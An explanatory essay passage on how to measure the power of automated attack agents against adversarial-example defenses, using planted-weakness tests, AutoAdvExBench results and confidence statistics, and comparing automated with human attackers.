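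The score describes one attack on one defense, so it can't measure power, which is defined over a population of defenses. To measure the power of an attack agent, which writes a new attack each time, a tester would have to plant weaknesses in many different defenses and count how many the agent breaks. The six defenses from 2020 in AutoAdvExBench are a small version of this test. The agents broke two, which suggests a power of about a third, but with only six cases, the result is consistent with anything from 4% to 78%.

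An automated attacker must break 29 breakable defenses in a row to show with 95% confidence that its power, the probability that it breaks a breakable defense, is at least 0.9. To show that its power is at least 0.99, it must break 299 in a row. Only about thirty published defenses have known breaks, so most of the defenses in the larger test would need to have planted weaknesses.

### Will the measured power carry over?

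A planted weakness may not resemble a natural one. The test leaves most of the network unchanged, so it should catch an attack that can't get a useful gradient through the network. But it doesn't reproduce a flaw that depends on the original last layer, or one that attackers could exploit only with an idea nobody has had yet.

An attack's power also varies from one defense to the next. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, did best, reducing accuracy to 0.71%, while an improved version of PGD reduced it to 8.16%. Yet FAB had failed completely against k-winners-take-all. Zimmermann and colleagues say that a new defense therefore needs its own evidence that the attack suits it, and that developers of unusual designs may have to write their own planted-weakness tests.

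An attacker's record is even weaker evidence when a defense was designed to survive that attacker. If a developer tries twenty breakable variants against an attacker that breaks 90% of breakable defenses, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives. This lowers a surviving defense's chance of being robust from 53% to 11%.

### Is this a reason to distrust automation?

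An attack that stops before it has covered every permitted alteration gives only an upper bound on robustness. This limit applies to human experts as well as automated attackers. If an expert spends two months on a defense and finds nothing, the defense's true robust accuracy may still be zero.

Human attackers also have imperfect power. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they attempted, so with 95% confidence their power against defenses of that kind is at least 0.79. If they had failed to break a fourteenth, then at a power of 0.79 that failure would have raised the defense's chance of being robust from 10% to only about 35%. Their true power may well be higher, but thirteen cases are too few to establish that.

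Failed attacks leave the same uncertainty in computer security. According to Nasr and colleagues, people in that field consider a defense robust when the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably get past it. Those failures count as evidence because the attackers are strong and know how the system works.

So the objection applies to anyone who treats a failed attack as proof, whether a person or a program made the attempt. It doesn't affect automated attackers' successes, since one confirmed adversarial example proves that the defense fails on that image. If anything, a program's power to find weaknesses is easier to measure than a person's. At the 2020 team's pace, working through 299 planted weaknesses would take almost four years. An agent could attempt them all for about $1,100, at $3.74 each, the highest cost per defense in the AutoAdvExBench preprint.
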